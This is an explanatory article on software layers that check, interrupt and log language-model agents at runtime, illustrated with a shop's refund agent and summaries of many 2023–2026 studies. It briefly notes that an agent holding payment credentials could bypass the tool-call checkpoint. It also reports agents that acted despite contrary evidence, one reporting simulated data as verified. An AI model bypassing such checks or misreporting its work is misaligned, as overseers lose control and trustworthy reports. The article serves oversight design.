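# Governance layers around language models: adding conflict checks, reflection steps and audit trails without retraining

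## What a governance layer is and where it sits

A governance layer is software outside a language model that checks, interrupts and records the model's work while it runs, without changing the model. Simple layers count words or look for forbidden phrases in an answer. More elaborate ones hold a payment until a person approves it, or make the model review its draft before anyone reads it. Researchers have designed such layers for general-purpose agents, for robots and for software that sorts cancer patients by risk.

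The appeal of a governance layer is largely practical. A business that rents a model from another company usually cannot retrain it, but its own staff can read and edit a rule in ordinary code. For example, *EndoGov* (2026) describes a system that applies clinical guidelines to endometrial cancer. When a guideline changes, its maintainers revise the rule layer and leave the trained components alone. Whether the layer leads to better decisions is harder to answer, and depends a good deal on where in the work it sits.

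### Models, prompts and agents

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (usually a word or part of one) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. The numbers that determine those probabilities are the model's weights, which are set during training. A large model has billions of them. The weights stay fixed after training, and engineers call each later use of the model inference, so "inference time" means the time when someone is using the finished model.

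The prompt is all the text the model receives before it writes: the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the surrounding software has looked up, and the user's latest message. A different prompt can produce a very different answer from the same weights. Much of what a governance layer does is change the prompt and run the model again.

An agent is a language model inside a loop that lets it act. The model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that typically gives the name of a function and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt, and the model then writes its next step. Because the model can't move money or delete a file without this software, a governance layer can also sit between the model's request and the action.

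The natural way to judge a layer is to compare it with the bare model, which is the same model run with the same settings but without the layer.

### The refund case

Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop. A customer asks it to refund 480 dollars for an order that is 35 days old. One of the shop's rules allows refunds within 30 days, and another requires a refund for any defective product. The customer claims that the product is defective but offers no proof.

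The two rules conflict only if the product is broken, and nobody has established whether it is. If it works, only the 30-day rule applies and the customer is five days late. A bare model can write a courteous approval or refusal without showing that the customer's claim had to be settled first. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem with language models. They present guesses and well-grounded inferences in the same confident prose, and readers mistake fluency for reliability. The paper is a conceptual framework and not an experiment, but the refund case fits the problem it describes.

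### Five places to act

Outside software can access the agent's work at five points. Any of these can be a checkpoint, where the layer pauses the work for a check or a reflection step (an extra model call that examines a draft, plan or pending action).

| Place | What the layer can read | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prompt reaches the model | The request, the operator's rules, retrieved documents | The contents of the prompt, or whether the model runs at all |
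| During generation | The text so far, and sometimes the model's reasoning or token probabilities | Where the text stops, and what feedback enters midway |
| After the answer | The complete answer | Whether to deliver, repair, return or withhold it |
| Before a tool call | The function, its arguments, the state of the session | Whether the action runs, and who must approve it |
| After the tool's result | What the action did or returned | What the model reads next, and whether to stop or undo |

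*Logical AI OS* (2026), a layer that tries to make models follow instructions more exactly, starts at the earliest of these places. It uses rules, not a model, to extract from the user's words whatever a program could later verify: a word limit, a number of items, a format such as a table, or words that the answer must or must not contain. For the refund, similar rules could work out from the order date that the 30 days have passed and add that fact to the prompt, but they could not control what the model did with it.

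A governance layer needs more access to act while the model is writing. *Logical AI OS* counts words and items for the model and controls when the answer may end. *interwhen*, a framework from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, has the model lay out its reasoning in a format that software can parse. It tests each partial solution against properties any partial solution should have, and steers the model only when necessary. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose going deeper, with a control loop that would detect instability inside the model and adjust how it chooses tokens. However, they describe the signals it would use as hypothesised, and the technical paper is still in preparation.

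The vendor partly decides how much a layer can read at this stage. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed vendors' documentation as of May 2026 and found that Anthropic could return a model's full reasoning text to the caller. OpenAI returned only summaries, and Google's API returned a cryptographic signature in place of the reasoning. A layer that depends on reading the reasoning may therefore work with one vendor but not another.

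A check after the answer is the easiest to add because it needs only the finished text. In *Logical AI OS*, a separate checker, which shares no code with the rules that process the request, measures the answer item by item. If an item fails, the layer either sends the model a description of the error and requests a rewrite, or patches only the failing part. But the finished text reveals little about how the system produced it. *EndoGov* compares a rule wrapper that corrects only the final label with rules that operate inside the decision process. The wrapper reduced rule violations in some settings, but it could not show whether the system had detected the relevant finding, which clauses it had considered or how it had resolved a conflict between them. Similarly, a filter that checks the sentence "your refund is on its way" cannot establish whether the agent looked at the order date, and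 the refund may already have been paid by the time the filter runs.

That is why a checkpoint should sit before the tool call. *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for agents that use tools, allows each proposed call, denies it, or asks the user to confirm it, depending on the tool, the arguments, the state of the session and the policy in force. Certain hard safety checks run before the ordinary rules, so a broad permission such as "this agent may issue refunds" does not override them. Such checks can be much faster than a reflection step, which requires a whole model call. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an engine that works out the consequences of its rules when it loads them, so each decision is only a lookup and takes less than a millisecond.

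*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) treats the choice between judging an action before it runs and judging it afterwards as the most consequential design decision. A check beforehand can prevent the action and also leaves a record, whereas a check afterwards can only raise an alarm. *Auditable Agents* (2026) adds that interception produces better evidence for later review, because the layer records the action, the policy check and the outcome whether or not the action went ahead. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* acknowledges that an agent that can write and run its own code may be able to bypass the checkpoint by calling a service directly. For example, an agent that holds the password to the payment system could issue a refund without using the refund function that the layer checks.

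After the action, the layer can check what happened. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which deals with robots, has the layer monitor execution, interrupt it when something looks abnormal, and start a rollback or recovery. In the shop example, if the payment service times out, the layer can check whether the 480 dollars already left the account before the agent tries again. Results also feed into the model's next step, so the layer can influence its later choices at this point. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) scores the agent's history after each action. When the score is zero, another model call writes a short plan for doing better, and the system keeps up to three of these plans in memory.

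### From critique loops to runtime layers

Having a model criticise its own draft became prominent through a training method. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a harmful request, criticise the answer against a written principle, and then rewrite it. In their example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends an app, then criticises that answer as an invasion of privacy, and finally declines to help. The researchers repeated this loop with principles drawn at random from a short list, then trained a model on the revised answers. They used the loop to produce training data, not to check a live system's answers. But critique and revision don't themselves require training, and papers from the next year used them without it.

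In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write a draft, comment on it and revise it, for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, the revised outputs scored about 20 points higher on average than the same models' single attempts. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6, but its score on school mathematics rose only from 92.9 to 93.1, and the weaker models gained as little in mathematics. The models had trouble finding their mathematical errors, and ChatGPT commented "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gain exceeded five points when an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong. A refund decision is more like the mathematics than the dialogue, because a well-written reply can still refund the wrong person.

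*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to agents. After a failed attempt, a model call writes down what went wrong, and the note goes into the prompt for the next attempt. In a simulated household, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over a series of trials, while an agent without the notes stopped improving after six or seven trials. The shop could not copy two parts of this set-up. In the question-answering experiments, the researchers detected failures by comparing answers with known correct ones, which the shop does not have. They also reset the household before each new trial, but the shop cannot reset a payment.

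*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) supplies the missing feedback by letting the model check its draft with a search engine or by running code, and then revise. This raised ChatGPT's F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, by an average of 7.7 points across three question-answering sets. Outside evidence generally helps, but an extra round of checking can make answers worse. On a set of school mathematics problems, an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, solved 70.1% at first, 68.3% after revising without a tool and 72.2% after revising with one. On another set, its score fell from 84.0% to 80.7% both with and without the tool, so the revisions must have introduced more errors than they fixed.

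Output validators developed alongside these loops. They are programs or small classifier models that inspect a model's input or output and block text that violates a policy. Ansari names ShieldGemma, Llama Guard and NeMo Guardrails as the foundational work, and all four vendors in his survey now sell or operate similar tools. Critique loops are also still in use. The smart-home agents use Reflexion, and Bell and colleagues at Duke University published a critique-and-revise method called Reflect in January 2026. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classes Self-Refine among the methods that improve answers by using more computation at inference time.

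The newer runtime layers focus on the model's actions rather than its text, as the permission checks in *Agentao* do. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes two others. Institutional AI, by Pierucci and colleagues, controls groups of agents through explicit governance graphs and logs that nobody can alter. Ge's Layered Governance Architecture combines isolated execution, checks on the agent's intent, authorisation between agents, and audit logging. *Silent Commitment Failure* also argues that such outside controls are necessary, because two of the three instruction-following models it tested gave no detectable warning before committing to a wrong output. That is a decent reason not to rely on a model to flag its own mistakes, but three models are too few to establish that outside control "cannot be avoided".

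Hobbyists and independent engineers have sketched similar layers on internet forums. Satcha, a newcomer to the forum LessWrong, built a wrapper with three tiers. One screens prompts for hostile patterns, another scores the risk and makes a decision, and the last verifies that decision. Satcha reports that in 73 tests all three tiers were necessary, and that the full wrapper moved toward refusal as an attacker applied more pressure. Satcha ran the tests and does not say in the post how many legitimate requests the wrapper refused, which a business would want to know. The forum's automatic filter also rejected the post as machine-written.

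Three other posts are of interest for their designs:

- *Irreversible Operations* reserves its strictest controls for actions that nobody can undo. These need an enforced delay, two people's authorisation and a written rationale.
- *What If AI Agents Weren't Black Boxes* has an ordinary program run the whole process and consult the model for single decisions. Its author points to a working program that evaluates email drafts.
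- *R0 as the Default State* puts a pause and a round of self-examination before every answer.

The proposal about irreversible operations applies most directly to the refund, because recovering a payment is harder than correcting a polite reply.

### A wrapper or a public rule

"Inference-time governance" has a second meaning in policy writing, where it refers to public regulation of how people use models rather than how developers train them. Existing law leans toward regulating training. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but sets no comparable threshold for use. Developers can now make a trained model more capable by letting it reason for longer or giving it tools, so a training threshold misses part of what regulators care about.

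Ansari identified twenty mechanisms that regulators could use instead. Six monitor use, seven verify that the monitoring is truthful, and seven enforce limits. Fifteen of the twenty have a commercial technical basis, meaning that a major provider already runs the underlying technology in production, though not necessarily in a form that would satisfy a regulator. Thirteen are adequate against a user with few resources who tries to misuse a model. None is adequate against a state that operates the model itself, with three rated partial and seventeen inadequate. One researcher made these ratings, and a second rater checked the readiness scores of seven mechanisms and agreed exactly on five.

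Several of the twenty mechanisms, including output filters, permission rules for agents and isolated environments for running tools, are the same ones a shop would put around its refund agent. The shop wants its own checks to work, but a regulator has to plan for an operator who would rather switch them off, and most of the mechanisms depend on the operator's cooperation.

Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, bases an argument of principle on that dependence. He argues that a company overseeing its own AI system is not governing it at all, just as a football team cannot referee its own match. He proposes a judgment layer that connects to the system while it runs but is structurally outside it, with its decisions open to inspection. His argument goes too far for everyday controls, because businesses routinely check their own payments and catch errors. Sawaf answers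 that self-policing institutions in other fields work under outside oversight. The software around the refund agent is outside the model's weights, but the shop's own engineers can rewrite it at any time, and an outsider has no reason to trust it until someone other than the shop can inspect it.

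## Finding conflicts and unstated assumptions

A program can compare two rules only after someone has written them in a form it can process. Most policies are written in prose, and one sentence may contain a duty, a condition and an exception. The first step is to split the policy into items with one requirement each. Each item also needs to list its source, the cases it covers, its exceptions and its priority relative to other items.

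### Turning a policy into items

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns written policies into rules for an agent's tools. Each rule has an identifier, a type, the tools it controls, a condition and the exact policy sentence it came from. For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that, when the cabin is basic economy, bans the tool that changes a reservation's flights.

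Whether a rule is a prohibition or a precondition matters most when a fact is missing. A prohibition blocks a tool while a condition holds, and a precondition blocks the tool until a condition holds. If the shop has lost the order date, the prohibition "block refunds on orders older than 30 days" lets the refund through, but the precondition "block refunds until the order is confirmed to be within 30 days" stops it.

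The refund case gives three items:

| Item | Source | Scope | Exceptions | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refund after 30 days | Shop policy | All orders | None written | Above customer requests; not ranked against the defect rule |
| Refund any defective product | Shop policy | Defective products | None written | Above customer requests; not ranked against the 30-day rule |
| Refund 480 dollars | Customer's message | This order | None | Below shop policy |

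The shop's rule in the first row allows refunds within 30 days, but strictly speaking it doesn't forbid later ones. Whoever writes the item has to settle with the shop whether later refunds are forbidden, because if they aren't, the two rules never conflict.

*CrossAudit* (2026), a system in which one vendor's model audits scientific work by another's, offers a good test for an item, which is that a competent reader should be able to decide it from named documents without further judgement. "The order is more than 30 days old" passes, but "be generous to loyal customers" does not. In the agent workflows that *Lean4Agent* (2026) examined, software could check 1,302 of 1,460 conditions, such as whether an agent had written certain content to a certain file. The other 158 needed a model's judgement, for example on whether there was enough evidence that a program fix was comprehensive.

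A language model can extract the items, but someone has to check them before a program enforces them. In Yu and colleagues' tests, 37% of the candidate rules from an airline policy and 13% from a retail policy had structural faults. The retail policy required agents to authenticate the customer first, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that authenticate customers. Another rule was structurally sound but reversed the policy's meaning. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, and the extracted rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. The researchers caught the error by replaying the rule over old transcripts, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

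### Four kinds of conflict

Conflicts call for different responses depending on what is in conflict.

| Conflict | Example in the shop | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Between a user's own requests | The customer wants the full refund and also a free replacement "instead" | Ask the user |
| Between a request and a policy | The customer wants a refund on day 35 for a product that works | Apply the ranking |
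| Between two principles | The 30-day limit and the duty to refund defective products | Apply a written ranking, or pass the case to a person |
| Between a plan and new evidence | The agent is about to pay when the payment record shows an earlier refund | Stop, seek evidence and revise the plan |

Ranking instructions by source can't resolve a conflict between a user's own requests. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added contradictions to 100 writing tasks, such as asking for an email with exactly five sentences and at least ten. When instructions contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text without alerting the user in 97.5% of cases, and even the best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, alerted the user in only 45%. The researchers then told four models to look for conflicts and ask before writing. The models asked for clarification on 82% to 96% of the conflicting instructions,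 but also on 22% to 53% of those without a conflict.

If the system doesn't ask the user which of two conflicting requests to follow, their order may decide the outcome. He et al. found that models tended to follow later requests. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found the reverse within a single message, where 14 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) followed the first of two conflicting lines 72% to 95% of the time. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both results may be right, but neither order is a good guide to what the user wanted.

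Other instructions don't contradict each other but are hard to follow together, such as keeping a reply short and covering every detail. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) uses the term "hard conflict" only for contradictory pairs and scores other pairs by how difficult they are to follow together. A layer that asked users about every difficult pair would soon annoy them.

A conflict between a request and a policy is simpler, because the shop's rules outrank the customer's wishes. Model developers try to train a similar ranking, called an instruction hierarchy, into their models. The operator's instructions come first, then the user's, then any text that tools return. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) separates the problem of which instruction prevails from ordinary instruction-following, which concerns whether the model can carry an instruction out.

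The evidence suggests that a layer should not leave this ranking to the model. Laddha and colleagues wrote 1,080 scenarios with incompatible instructions, such as different ways to capitalise a field name, varied only how each instruction reached the model, and scored nearly 1.9 million replies. When an operator's instruction at the start conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model followed the later lines in most cases, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the operator when they acted. Even with explicit priority numbers, no model followed a two-level ranking in at least 95% of usable replies. By the researchers' keyword count, at most 2.9% of the replies that chose a side in a two-way conflict flagged or hedged it. The conflicts were mostly low-stakes choices about formats, files and tools, and the study included no closed commercial models. *How Language Models Choose Sides*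 (2026) found a similar split among eight models. Some favoured the operator, some favoured the user, and in others the channel made no difference.

A second model may not judge these conflicts reliably either. In *IF-RewardBench* (2026), most judge models did worse than random guessing on a set of short examples where operator and user instructions often conflicted. They tended to prefer the answer that obeyed the user, a bias that ordinary code comparing two rank fields doesn't have.

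Two principles from the same source are harder to rank, and whoever wrote them may not notice the conflict until a case exposes it. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such cases in model specifications, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had models write over 300,000 requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. Twelve models answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. The answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

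The researchers then used three models to judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification. All five failed to comply in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. The rate rose from 0.7% in the least divisive scenarios to 9.7% in the most divisive. When five quite different answers all violate the specification, there may be no answer that complies with it. In one case, a refusal violated the principle of assuming good intentions, and a helpful answer violated a safety restriction.

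This is indirect evidence, because the judges agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They disagreed, for instance, about a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution. One judge found no false statements in it, while another considered the omission a breach of factual accuracy. The method is still useful to a business with a long policy, whose staff could give several models the same invented cases and reread the relevant parts of the policy when the answers differ.

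If the policy ranks the two principles, the layer can apply that ranking. If it doesn't, the case should go to someone with authority over the policy, because more facts about the customer won't settle which principle takes priority. That person can record the decision as a written exception, so that the next such case doesn't need human review.

Conflicts between a plan and new evidence appear only once the work has begun. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed agent runs and found that in 68 of them, or 72%, evidence against the mistaken belief or action was available before the failure showed. The agents acted on it in only 7 runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one run, a verification agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Replanning rarely helped, because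 the agents typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. So if the refund agent finds an earlier payment, it has to drop the belief that the shop still owes money, not just try another payment method.

### Rules, models and solvers

Rules need the least compute to detect conflicts, but they match only the wordings that someone anticipated. *Logical AI OS*, by the independent researcher Joe Yuan, tests its reading rules on two sets of sentences with previously unseen phrasings.

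| Reading test | Earlier set (125 sentences) | Later set (115 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting requests detected | 13 of 15 | 8 of 10 |
| False alarms where there was no conflict | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Newly phrased requests read | 22 of 35 | 32 of 38 |
| Non-requests wrongly taken as requests | 6 of 40 (15%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |

The conflict results look good, but the tests are very small. A detector that raised a false alarm one time in four would still have about a 6% chance of raising none in ten sentences. A Claude model that took part in the research wrote the sentences, all in Chinese, and a second annotator labelled them independently. The layer reads only the current message. Yuan set six thresholds in advance, based on how often the two annotators agreed, and only the 13 of 15 result met its threshold.

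The weaker reading results also affect conflict detection, because the layer can't compare a request it missed. Yuan considers it more serious when the layer detects a request that nobody made, since it may then make the model rewrite a good answer to satisfy that request. The layer also can't yet ask the user about a conflict it has found. In three cases, a reasoning model received requests that were contradictory, hard to satisfy or misread, then looped until it ran out of budget and returned an empty answer.

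Models cope better with unfamiliar wording. He and colleagues also asked models directly whether an instruction contained a conflict, and scored the answers using F1, which balances missed conflicts against false alarms. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 91.5% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3%, but several models with fewer than 7 billion weights did worse than random guessing. Conflicts between different types of requirement were harder to find. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7% on conflicts within one type, such as two length limits, but 74.6% on conflicts across types, such as a required phrase that clashed with the required tone.

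However, about half the instructions in that test contained a deliberate contradiction. Real policies probably contain far fewer, so a larger share of the alarms will be false. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) compared methods on ten privacy policies. An older rule-based tool reported five contradictions, but the older tools found no valid ones (0% effective precision). The language models reported about 31 on average, but only 26.3% were valid in the best configuration. With so many false alarms, it is better to ask a question when a model reports a contradiction than to refuse a customer.

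Formal constraint checking translates the rules into logic and uses a solver, a program that searches for values that make every statement true at once. *MANTRA* (2026) uses a solver called Z3 when it builds tests for agents. It looks for sequences of actions that pass the compliance checks but break the model of how the workflow operates, or that fit the model but fail the checks. In a warehouse, for example, a workflow rule may let an agent assign a picker only if the product is in stock.

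The refund takes three statements:

1. If the order is more than 30 days old, there is no refund.
2. If the product is defective, there is a refund.
3. The order is 35 days old.

A solver will find these rules consistent because they can all hold if the product works. To expose the conflict, the layer has to add the statement "the product is defective" and run the solver again. The solver then finds no solution, because the first rule forbids the refund that the second requires. Comparing the two runs shows that the conflict depends on the product being defective, which is more useful than a yes-or-no answer about consistency.

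A solver can also consider many rules at once. The compiler in *NOMOS* uses simpler checks that need no solver and look for most faults one rule at a time. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that two rules can each pass these checks and still lock the agent out together, if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other. But a solver checks only the translated rules, which can be consistent and still misstate the policy.

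A system can also be accurate without being consistent. *Governed Self-Improvement for Logical Reasoning* used 200 logic questions, grouped into 40 families of related questions, to test a system that revises its own reasoning. When a solver checked each revision, the rate of contradictions within families was 0.675, compared with 0.740 for the unrevised baseline. Unrestricted revision reached perfect accuracy but raised the rate to 0.775. The improvement with the solver was modest, and the questions were far tidier than a shop's policy.

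The shop could reasonably run a solver whenever the policy changes, use ordinary rules for dates and amounts, and have a model read the customer's free text. A conflict found by any of the three can then trigger a checkpoint.

### The assumption register

The solver's second run depended on a fact that nobody had established. An assumption register keeps such facts visible by listing what the work relies on and marking each item as confirmed, assumed or not yet obtained.

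*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard for when an agent may act on such items. If a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, the request assumes that only one reservation fits the name. The agent may go ahead if its records show this, if the user has answered a question about it, or if the agent tells the user about the doubt while the cancellation can still be undone. The first two would justify marking the item as confirmed. Telling the user about the doubt leaves the item as an assumption, and gives the shop little protection because a refund is hard to recover.

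The researchers tested 36 older agents on 16 tasks of this kind. When the search listed two matching records, only 6 agents acted in more than half of their runs. When it showed one record and only counted the second, 23 did. The three newest models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, never acted in either case. But when the search returned only the first match, with no sign of another, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs. If a search returns the same result for one record and for two, no agent can tell them apart without asking. A layer therefore has to check what its lookups can reveal before it marks anything as confirmed.

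Stating an assumption openly can help, but it does not replace checking it. In another set of tasks, the user wanted to delete or deactivate something that was still in use, such as a folder with a file in it. Among 27 agents that acted reliably when nothing stood in the way, 67% of runs went ahead despite a record that showed the problem. When the user added the false claim that the folder was empty, the rate fell to 28%, apparently because the claim gave the agents something to check. But adding "there is only one reservation" raised the rate from 65% to 78% among 18 agents.

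The layer can fill the register by listing the conditions of every rule that applies to the pending action. This also identifies facts that the agent never received. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes agents that break a rule because the relevant facts, such as a document's sensitivity, are absent from everything they have read. The layer should mark these facts as not yet obtained rather than let the model guess them.

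For the refund, the register might begin like this:

| Item | Status | Basis | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order is 35 days old | Confirmed | Order record | The 30-day rule |
| The product is defective | Assumed | Customer's statement | The defect rule, and whether the two rules conflict |
| Photo or inspection of the product | Not yet obtained | None | The status of the defect |
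| No earlier refund for this order | Not yet obtained | Payment record not yet checked | Whether the shop owes anything |
| Which rule prevails if both apply | Not yet obtained | Policy gives no ranking | The decision, if the product is defective |

The agent can look up the payment record, but it has to ask the customer for a photo. Only the shop can supply the ranking, which is needed only if the product turns out to be defective.

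*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) shows how software might keep such a list up to date. After each session with a personal assistant, a model updates a ledger from the new conversation. Each entry includes who proposed it, its scope, its evidence and its previous version. The assistant's own proposals stay pending until the user accepts them, so repeating a guess doesn't turn it into an agreed fact. Before an action with side effects, the agent's model finds the relevant entry, and fixed rules decide whether the action may run. If this gate breaks down, the action goes ahead, whereas a shop that pays out money would want it blocked.

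Updates are difficult because new information often undermines an old entry without mentioning it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios of this kind and found that they often accepted outdated assumptions in a user's question. The models also had trouble identifying when one change should invalidate related memories. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends attaching each assumption to the claims and evidence it supports, since a change can also invalidate approvals. It recommends tracking only critical assumptions to keep the list short enough to use.

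In the refund case, suppose the customer sends a photo of a cracked screen and the shop accepts it as proof of a defect. The layer marks the defect as confirmed, withdraws any draft refusal that relied on the 30-day rule alone, and passes the conflict between the two rules to a manager. If the manager approves the refund, the layer links that approval to the photo. If the shop finds out before the payment goes out that the photo shows a different product, the layer marks the defect as an assumption again and the manager has to reconsider.

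## Choosing when to stop for reflection

A detected conflict is a good reason to stop the refund agent. A layer can also stop it every few steps, when the model's confidence seems low, when the work stalls, or just before money leaves the account. Each stop takes time and computation, and reconsidering can sometimes lead the model to abandon a correct decision. A layer therefore needs a way to identify which stops are worth making.

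### When a stop pays

Suppose the agent is about to issue the refund. Let p be the chance that this step is wrong, and L the loss if it is. If the agent doesn't stop to reflect, the shop's expected loss is p·L.

With a stop, the shop always pays k, the cost of stopping. If the step is wrong, reflection corrects it with chance c, so a wrong step gets through with chance p(1 − c). If the step is right, reflection spoils it with chance f, which produces a new wrong step with chance (1 − p)f. The expected cost is then

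k + p(1 − c)L + (1 − p)f·L

The stop pays when this is less than p·L. Subtracting p(1 − c)L from both sides gives the rule:

**p·c·L > k + (1 − p)·f·L**

The left side is the loss that reflection prevents. The right side is the cost of the stop plus the damage to steps that were right. Here is the rule with invented values of L = 480 dollars, c = 0.4, f = 0.02 and k = 0.50 dollars:

| Chance of error (p) | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does the stop pay? |
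|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 × 0.4 × 480 = 9.60 | 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.02 × 480 = 9.62 | No, by two cents |
| 0.20 | 0.20 × 0.4 × 480 = 38.40 | 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.02 × 480 = 8.18 | Yes, by 30.22 dollars |

Rearranging the rule gives the break-even point, p = (k + f·L) / ((c + f)·L), which is just over 5% here. Almost all of the cost in the first row (9.12 dollars of the 9.62) comes from reflection spoiling right steps. If it never did so, stopping would be worthwhile at any p above about 0.3%.

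For a 5-dollar refund, with the other values unchanged, p would have to exceed 29%. Larger refunds lower this threshold, but never below f/(c + f), or about 4.8%, because L multiplies the damage as well as the benefit. High stakes alone therefore don't justify a reflection step. They are a better reason to use a check that rarely spoils a right decision, such as a program that compares dates.

The rule also assumes that every wrong step costs the same. If a shop wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may complain and get the money later, but a refund paid by mistake is probably gone. A shop that knows what each kind of mistake costs should use a separate figure for each.

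### Five triggers

A trigger approximates the rule without the work of evaluating it at every step. Conflicts, uncertainty and stalled work suggest that p is high, and a high-stakes action means that L is high. A fixed schedule doesn't take p or L into account, but it limits how long a mistake can go unreviewed.

| Trigger | What it misses | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule, such as every three steps | Mistakes that take effect between stops | Reviews that repeat "no issues", and longer runs with no better results |
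| Detected conflict | Errors that contradict nothing on record, such as a claimed defect that nobody questioned | No stops on runs that turn out wrong |
| Measured uncertainty | Confident mistakes | Wrong refunds with high confidence scores, or good runs that go wrong after a stop |
| Lack of progress | An agent that moves quickly towards the wrong result | Short, tidy runs that end in a bad payment, or stops that cut off a slow but sound search |
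| Costly or irreversible action | Earlier mistakes that make the action look right | Approved payments that rest on a false fact from earlier in the run |

A bad reflection schedule is easy to spot because the log fills up with reviews that find nothing. When a conflict trigger misses a conflict, it leaves no record, so the team has to check a sample of runs in which it never fired.

### The ReFlect controller

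*ReFlect* (Huang, 2026), which is unrelated to Bell and colleagues' Reflect, combines all five triggers in one controller. The controller is ordinary code that works from a structured record outside the model. The record lists goals, assumptions and whatever depends on them, evidence with its sources, conflicts, and decisions marked as reversible or not. It also holds a shortened history and saved states that the agent can return to.

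Each step of the work goes like this:

1. The controller builds a prompt from the record.
2. The model writes its next step in ordinary prose.
3. A separate model call extracts any new evidence, assumptions, decisions and conflicts from that prose and adds them to the record.
4. The controller goes through its triggers in order of rank and chooses at most one operation.
5. The controller updates its own state, and the loop ends if the task is complete.

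| Rank | Trigger | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A new conflict | Inspect |
| High | Uncertainty score above 0.6 | Inspect |
| Medium | Too many steps since the last reflection | Stabilise: shorten the history and save the current state |
| Medium | Too many steps without progress | Diversify: try several continuations, three by default, and keep the best |
| Low | A pending major decision | Inspect |

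Inspect is a model call that reads only the record, not the full text of the work. It returns the type of fault, its severity and the items it affects. If the diagnosis is critical, a fourth operation, Transform, follows immediately. Transform can withdraw an unsupported assumption and everything that depends on it, or return to a saved state and make a new plan. Apart from this follow-up, the controller intervenes only once per step, so longer repairs take several steps.

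The controller calculates the uncertainty score from the shares of unvalidated assumptions, weak evidence and blocked goals, and from the number of unresolved conflicts. The score does not measure the model's confidence in its answer.

The controller has five states. It starts in "explore" and moves to "execute" once there is a committed plan. When at least 75% of the lowest-level goals are done and none is blocked, it moves to "verify", where the prompt presents assumptions as claims to challenge. If verification finds no problems, the controller moves to "consolidate". If verification fails or critical problems arise during execution, it moves to "recover", and returns to "execute" only when the uncertainty score drops below 0.4 and no critical conflict remains.

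In the refund case, the extraction call should record the defect as an assumption and the clash between the two rules as a conflict. The conflict triggers an inspection. If the diagnosis is critical, Transform withdraws the assumption and any draft approval that relied on it, and the agent waits in "recover" until a photo arrives.

The ranking works better for puzzles than for payments. If routine tidying is due just as the agent is about to pay, the tidying uses up the one intervention allowed at that step and the payment isn't inspected. A shop should take payments out of the ranking and put them behind a gate that blocks any payment that hasn't passed a check.

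### How ReFlect performed

Huang first tested a fixed schedule without the controller. Two open-weight models with about 70 billion weights, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, had to stop every three steps and go through a five-point checklist on their own reasoning. Huang compared this with direct answering and with ReAct, a standard agent loop that alternates reasoning and action, in a total of 360 runs. The checklist never produced the best score outright in any domain with reported results. Of 100 reflection blocks by Qwen, 90 were boilerplate. Reflection changed the answer in only one of 120 runs, from one wrong answer to another.

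The full controller averaged 15.0% on 300 problems per model, the same as direct step-by-step answering. A version without the reflective operations scored 16.7%, and adding a fixed stopping rule and a vote among several answers raised that to 18.7%. When Huang replaced the record and its operations with ordinary Python code for the mathematics and finance problems, the average rose to 28.0%.

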